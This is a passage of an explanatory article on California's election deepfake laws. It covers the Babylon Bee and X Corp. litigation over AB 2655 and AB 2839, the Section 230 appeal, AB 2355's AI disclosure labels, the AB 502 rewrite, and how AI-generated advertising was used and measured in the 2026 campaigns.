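He told the parties to discuss it. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, a term broad enough to cover almost any website where users post. The *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) names Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as examples. Because the creators no longer faced enforcement on those sites, both sides agreed that Mendez did not need to decide the free speech claims. He approved the agreement on 28 August.

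His free speech ruling the next day therefore concerned only AB 2839. According to the timeline in Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, the court found both laws unconstitutional. That is true of AB 2655 only in the loose sense that federal law's power to preempt state law comes from the Constitution.

The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment on AB 2655. It also binds only the Attorney General and the Secretary of State, although AB 2655 also let candidates, local prosecutors and others sue. They would probably lose under Mendez's reasoning, but the platform might still have to defend the case. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a separate case about social media addiction that Section 230 can provide a defence to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

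### California's appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025 (*The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, No. 25-6138). The state filed its opening brief in January 2026, and the challengers answered on 11 March. California accepts that X and Rumble are interactive computer services and that their users supply the posts. It disputes only whether AB 2655 treats the companies as publishers. X Corp. quotes and answers the state's arguments in its brief.

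California's central argument is that publishers make choices, while platforms have "no editorial discretion about whether to remove or label" content that AB 2655 covers. X Corp. replies that deciding whether the law covers a post, such as the Vance clip, takes a great deal of judgment, and that Section 230 prevents states from taking away a platform's choice. If California were right, a state could avoid Section 230 simply by requiring websites to remove all "defamatory" posts.

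In a more promising version of this argument, the state compares platforms to distributors, such as bookshops. Traditionally, a newspaper could be liable for a libel it printed, but a bookshop was liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. California says AB 2655 likewise applies only to platforms that knowingly spread prohibited content. X Corp. points out that the law also covers reckless disregard, and that a bookshop does not have to investigate disputed political claims within 72 hours. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question say Section 230 protects distributors as well as publishers, but the Ninth Circuit has not decided it.

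California also argues that AB 2655 does not require platforms to monitor what users post, because they need only respond to reports. *Calise* gives this some support, since it treats a duty to monitor as a sign that a law targets publishing. X Corp. replies that removing posts is also publishing work, and that the rule about "substantially similar" copies does require monitoring. The second claim is less certain, because the rule applies when a platform discovers a copy or is alerted to one, so it may not require platforms to search for copies. But X Corp. doesn't need to win this point if the duty to remove posts is enough to show that the law targets publishing.

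The state's weakest argument is that platforms would be liable for disobeying a statute, not for publishing. Every law creates a duty to obey it, so this reasoning would exempt almost any state law from Section 230. The Ninth Circuit has already applied Section 230 to claims under statutes, including California's unfair competition law in *Calise*. The state cites *A.B. v. Salesforce* (2024), in which another federal appeals court let trafficking victims sue a software company. But Salesforce could have met its duty by refusing to sell its tools to a business involved in trafficking, without reviewing anyone's posts.

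California compares AB 2655 to the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. X Corp. responds that preemption does not apply to that law because Congress passed it. A federal version of AB 2655 would therefore avoid preemption too, though it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

*Barnes* is the main obstacle for California. In that case, the Ninth Circuit said that making a company liable for failing to remove content "necessarily involves treating the liable party as a publisher". A later three-judge panel would normally have to follow that decision. The state can try to distinguish *Barnes* by pointing to AB 2655's knowledge requirement, but a requirement to remove posts still closely fits the wording of *Barnes*.

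### The free speech argument

Alliance Defending Freedom's brief for Rumble, the Babylon Bee, Rickert and Kohls argues that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit could uphold the judgment on this ground even though the trial judge did not reach it. The brief argues that the law discriminates by content and viewpoint, compels speech through its labels and permits *prior restraints*, which are orders that stop speech in advance. It adds that the law interferes with Rumble's own right to decide what to carry. X Corp. supports this argument in a footnote but does not develop it.

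The creators have a harder case against AB 2655 than against AB 2839, because AB 2655 exempts satire without requiring a label. They reply that a rushed moderator may not recognise a joke. The fact-checking site Snopes once consulted 15 sources about a Babylon Bee article titled "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" and concluded that it had "no basis in fact". Snopes classified it as satire only later.

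The brief also relies on the expert Christopher Lucas, who said studies find that deepfakes have small or statistically insignificant effects compared with false text. This suggests that California may have singled out the wrong medium, but it does not show that deepfakes are harmless, because false text can mislead people too. Lucas also warned that a ban could make voters too trusting of the fakes that got through. He recommended teaching people to judge sources, and California's own expert agreed that media literacy can help people identify deepfakes.

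Outside groups filed eleven briefs supporting the challengers, according to X Corp.'s law firm, Cahill (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, disputed the state's distinction between publishers and distributors. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that such laws lead platforms to remove too much because platforms cannot easily tell malicious deepfakes from parody. The Washington Legal Foundation and two other groups argued that AB 2655 would fail under the First Amendment even if Section 230 did not apply (WLF, *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, 2026).

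The March 2026 briefs are the latest known step in the appeal. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Mendez about Section 230, it will not need to decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. If it vacates his judgment, California's agreement not to enforce the law will end, and the Ninth Circuit could either decide the free speech claims itself or return them to Mendez. He has already rejected much of the same wording in AB 2839.

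## The 2026 elections: what California can still enforce

Californians elected a new governor on 3 November 2026 under different deepfake rules from those Newsom signed in 2024. The state had agreed not to enforce AB 2655 unless an appeals court reinstated it. Legislators had rewritten AB 2839 six weeks before the vote. AB 2355, the disclosure law for political advertisements, remained in force.

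### AB 2355: a label on campaign advertisements

AB 2355 applies only to committees, which in California law are people or groups that raise or spend more than a set amount on elections. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024), a committee that creates, first publishes or first distributes an advertisement must include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" if its images, audio or video meet either of these tests:

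- AI created the material entirely, and a reasonable person would wrongly take it for authentic.
- AI altered the material so much that a reasonable person would understand it in a fundamentally different way from the original.

AB 730 required both conditions, but AB 2355 requires only one. AB 2355 exempts cosmetic adjustments, colour edits, cropping and resizing. It has no exemption for satire, and it applies regardless of how close an election is.

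AB 2355's label requirement is much less demanding than the one AB 2839 imposed on satirists. A candidate's television advertisement must show the label for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4% of the screen's height. Videos from outside groups must show it for five seconds, or ten if they run longer than 30 seconds. Some social media advertisements may not need the label if their only cost is staff time. That exemption matters more now that one employee can make a video in an afternoon, although paying for the AI tool might count as another cost.

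The Fair Political Practices Commission can seek a court order or impose a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. A violation is not a misdemeanour. The bill had no urgency clause, so it took effect on 1 January 2025, and the 2026 races were its first major test. It does not apply to campaigns for Congress. Adam Silver, the commission's chair, acknowledged in Campaigns & Elections' *California’s Top Politics Watchdog on AI and Influencers* that the state has no real power over federal campaigns.

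### Which images need the label

The commission received complaints that campaigns had used AI-altered images without the label. Its lawyers, Bainbridge and Norton (2026), in *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401*, proposed a regulation to clarify the "reasonable person" tests, and the commissioners adopted it 4–0 on 20 August. Under the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), AI material needs the label if it:

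- shows an identifiable person saying or doing something they did not say or do;
- realistically depicts something that did not exist, happen or look that way;
- presents a person's appearance or voice in a materially different way from the unaltered original.

Obvious animations and cartoons do not need it.

Norton gave examples at the meeting, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Minutes of Hearing, Public Session* (2026). A slight change to a candidate's smile would not require the label, but changing supporters' signs so that a real rally looked materially different would. So would using a copy of a candidate's voice to make a statement the candidate never made. An AI-generated stock picture of the State Capitol would not normally need the label, but a picture of the Capitol on fire that the advertisement presented as real would.

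The regulation's wording is broader than these examples. A realistic AI picture of a generic classroom depicts something that did not exist, yet Norton said it would not need a label by itself. A photorealistic joke can also show a real politician doing something they did not do, and the regulation exempts this kind of humour only in cartoons and animation. Silver told the meeting that the need for a label depends on whether the material, in context, would mislead a reasonable person about its authenticity. His version is closer to the statute, but a cautious campaign lawyer might follow the regulation's text and label the joke.

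### Enforcement so far

Neither the August memo nor the minutes mention a penalty under AB 2355. This doesn't show that the commission will ignore violations, because its cases can take years. Some cases it approved at the same meeting had file numbers from 2020 and 2021. According to the Daily Journal, Silver's priority is transparency before an election rather than penalties after it. Ethics agencies in San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego told the commission's staff that they had not yet encountered specific problems with AI disclosures.

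Investigators may also struggle to prove that a campaign used AI. A panel held by the Fair Political Practices Commission concluded that no detection method is perfect. In August the commission clarified that committees must keep copies of all their advertisements, and added that they must keep any authentic image, audio or video they gave to an AI system, including its metadata. Investigators can then compare the original with the result. This helps less when a campaign generates an image from a written prompt, because there is no original to keep.

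### Could the label survive a challenge?

As of August 2026, AB 2355 had not faced a challenge like those against the other two laws. It covers much less speech than they do, bans none of it and creates no liability for platforms. Bainbridge and Norton, who work for the agency that enforces AB 2355, think this is why it has not been challenged in the same way. The law also treats flattering and damaging advertisements alike, which avoids the viewpoint discrimination Mendez found in AB 2839. Unlike AB 2839, which required a label on satire, it does not single out jokes.

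California also has a better claim here to the lenient test that courts use for campaign finance disclosures, because AB 2355 adds one line to notices that many committees must already put on their ads. But funding notices identify the speaker, whereas the AI label discloses that AI was used, without identifying which part of the ad is fake. A committee that used AI to alter the signs in an image of a rally must use the same wording as one that used it to fabricate a confession, and neither would need the label if it had made the same changes without AI.

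The label also has a drawback. Silver cited research by the American Association of Political Consultants which found that AI disclaimers change how some voters interpret a message. He said the disclaimer was becoming "an intermediary between the recipient and the speaker". A challenger could quote that admission. A loss of trust would not by itself make the label unconstitutional, since voters may also distrust an advertisement when they learn who paid for it. California would have more trouble defending the label on a committee's realistic parody, because Mendez's objection that a disclaimer ruins the joke would apply again, though to a smaller label.

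### What the injunction left of AB 2839

Mendez's final order stopped the Attorney General and the Secretary of State from enforcing AB 2839 against the plaintiffs. He probably limited the order to them because the Supreme Court had held two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*, that federal judges generally may not block a policy for people outside the case. Everyone else in California remained formally subject to a law that he considered invalid in all its uses.

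Other speakers were at risk mainly from private suits, because an order against two state officials does not bind private plaintiffs. A candidate could still have sued another satirist, or in principle even Kohls, in state court. The defendant could have cited Mendez's reasoning, but a state judge would not have had to follow it.

California does not appear to have appealed this ruling, and legislators changed the law instead. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes an appeal over AB 2655 but mentions none over AB 2839.

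### The 2026 replacement

Pellerin and Berman introduced AB 502 in February 2025, between Mendez's two rulings. Newsom signed it on 19 September 2026, and it took effect immediately so that it would cover the November election. It rewrites the section of the Elections Code that AB 2839 added. The table compares the old wording with the text in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026).

| | AB 2839 | AB 502 |
|---|---|---|
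| Fakes of candidates | Reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | Material to a voter's electoral decisions or to public confidence in the election |
| Period before an election | 120 days | 30 days |
| Period after an election | 60 days, for elections officials and voting equipment | 38 days, for elections officials and voting equipment |
| Satire | Exempt only with a label | Exempt if a reasonable person would recognise it; otherwise needs a label |
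| Label on a video | No smaller than the largest other text | At least 4% of the video's height or width, whichever is less |
| Who can sue | Any viewer, candidates, committees and elections officials | The person depicted, candidates and committees in the election, and elections officials |

The official digest gives the impression that only the person depicted can sue, but the statute's text also includes the others.

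Legislators dropped the requirement of harm to a candidate, so a flattering fake can now break the law as easily as a damaging one. That change removed the main basis for Mendez's finding of viewpoint discrimination. Without that finding, a judge reviewing AB 502 might have to make the use-by-use comparison that EPIC wanted.

The shorter window also helps the state, because the argument that corrections may come too late is more plausible in the last month of a campaign than four months before the vote. In 2026 the ban on candidate fakes began on 4 October. The Harris video would have been outside the new window when Kohls first posted it. With his title, it would probably also count as recognisable satire, though an October repost without the title would be a harder case.

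AB 502 does not adopt the narrower designs Mendez had suggested. It covers much more than false information about how to vote, and it requires no proof that a fake misled anyone. A rival campaign can sue even if the fake neither depicted nor hurt its candidate. The law is still content-based, so California would again have to satisfy strict scrutiny. The phrase "material to a voter's electoral decisions" may also be too vague, because voters care about different things. It is unclear whether the 2025 injunction protects Kohls and the other plaintiffs from enforcement of the new wording.

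AB 502 avoids the dispute over Section 230 because it imposes no liability on online services for what their users post.

If a court struck down AB 502, candidates could still rely on AB 730, which the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026) extended. AB 730 is easier to comply with because anyone can avoid liability by labelling a fake, while AB 502 gives that option only to satirists and to candidates who post fakes of themselves.

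### Minnesota

Mendez's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and slightly more than half of US states have laws on AI in campaign advertising. Most require disclosure, but Minnesota makes distributing some election deepfakes a crime. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative, challenged that law on 27 September 2024, ten days after Kohls sued California. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino denied them a preliminary injunction in *Kohls v. Ellison*, partly because Kohls's clearly labelled parodies did not seem to fall under the law. In California, by contrast, the state's refusal to say whether its law covered the Harris video helped Kohls win. X Corp. separately challenged the Minnesota law in April 2025.

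### AI in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns nationwide had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements by mid-October 2026, and Republican groups accounted for about 80% of the messages. *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising* (Amos, 2026) cites these figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising.

Most of the best-known California examples were obvious fantasy. Steve Hilton, who lost the governor's race to Xavier Becerra, appeared as a gladiator before a crowd that included Becerra and Newsom. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a July advertisement in which Newsom operates a robotic Democratic Party machine that chooses Becerra as his successor. A reasonable person would not mistake either scene for a real event, so the statute would probably not require a label.

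A mailer in a San Diego suburb is closer to what legislators had in mind. It showed a male school board candidate behind a desk and his female opponent at a bake sale that never happened. If a committee paid for the mailer, AB 2355 would probably require the label, because the picture looked realistic and showed an identifiable person doing something she had not done. But the opponent complained that the image was sexist, which a label would not have addressed.

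Whether AB 2355 applies to a video can depend on who made it. The most famous video shows Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman. Amos attributes the depiction to Pratt, but WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine* calls the video fan-made. AB 2355 would not apply to a fan who was not a committee, however realistic the video. It might also not apply to a campaign that only reposted the fan's work, because the duty falls on whoever "originally" publishes or distributes an advertisement.

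### How much AI do campaigns use?

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, November 2026) examined websites, X posts and emails from a dataset of 12,977 candidates in elections from 2023 to 2025. It did not cover the 2026 races. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1% of about 105,000 images. The researchers then checked 505 X posts with flagged images and found no AI disclosure from the candidate or the platform on any of them.

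The image figures are uncertain. The researchers tested the model on 340 images from an earlier study, half of them labelled as AI-made. It missed about a third of those and wrongly flagged about 18 of the other 170, or roughly one in ten. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images, so its false alarm rate must have been lower on them, but the researchers did not measure it. Some of the 505 posts may therefore have had nothing to disclose, and the true share of AI-made images could be higher or lower than 6.1%.

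The study found more detectable AI in state legislative and US House races in 2025 than in 2024. This trend is more reliable than the totals if the tools' errors stayed roughly constant. Candidates in states with AI election laws did not use less AI overall, but most of those laws don't restrict ordinary uses of AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the laws deter deception.

The study also cannot show how many campaigns broke the law. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not judge whether the flagged content was deceptive. AB 2355 does not cover text, and most of the elections in their sample took place before it took effect. They left out video, so their method would have missed the Harris parody.
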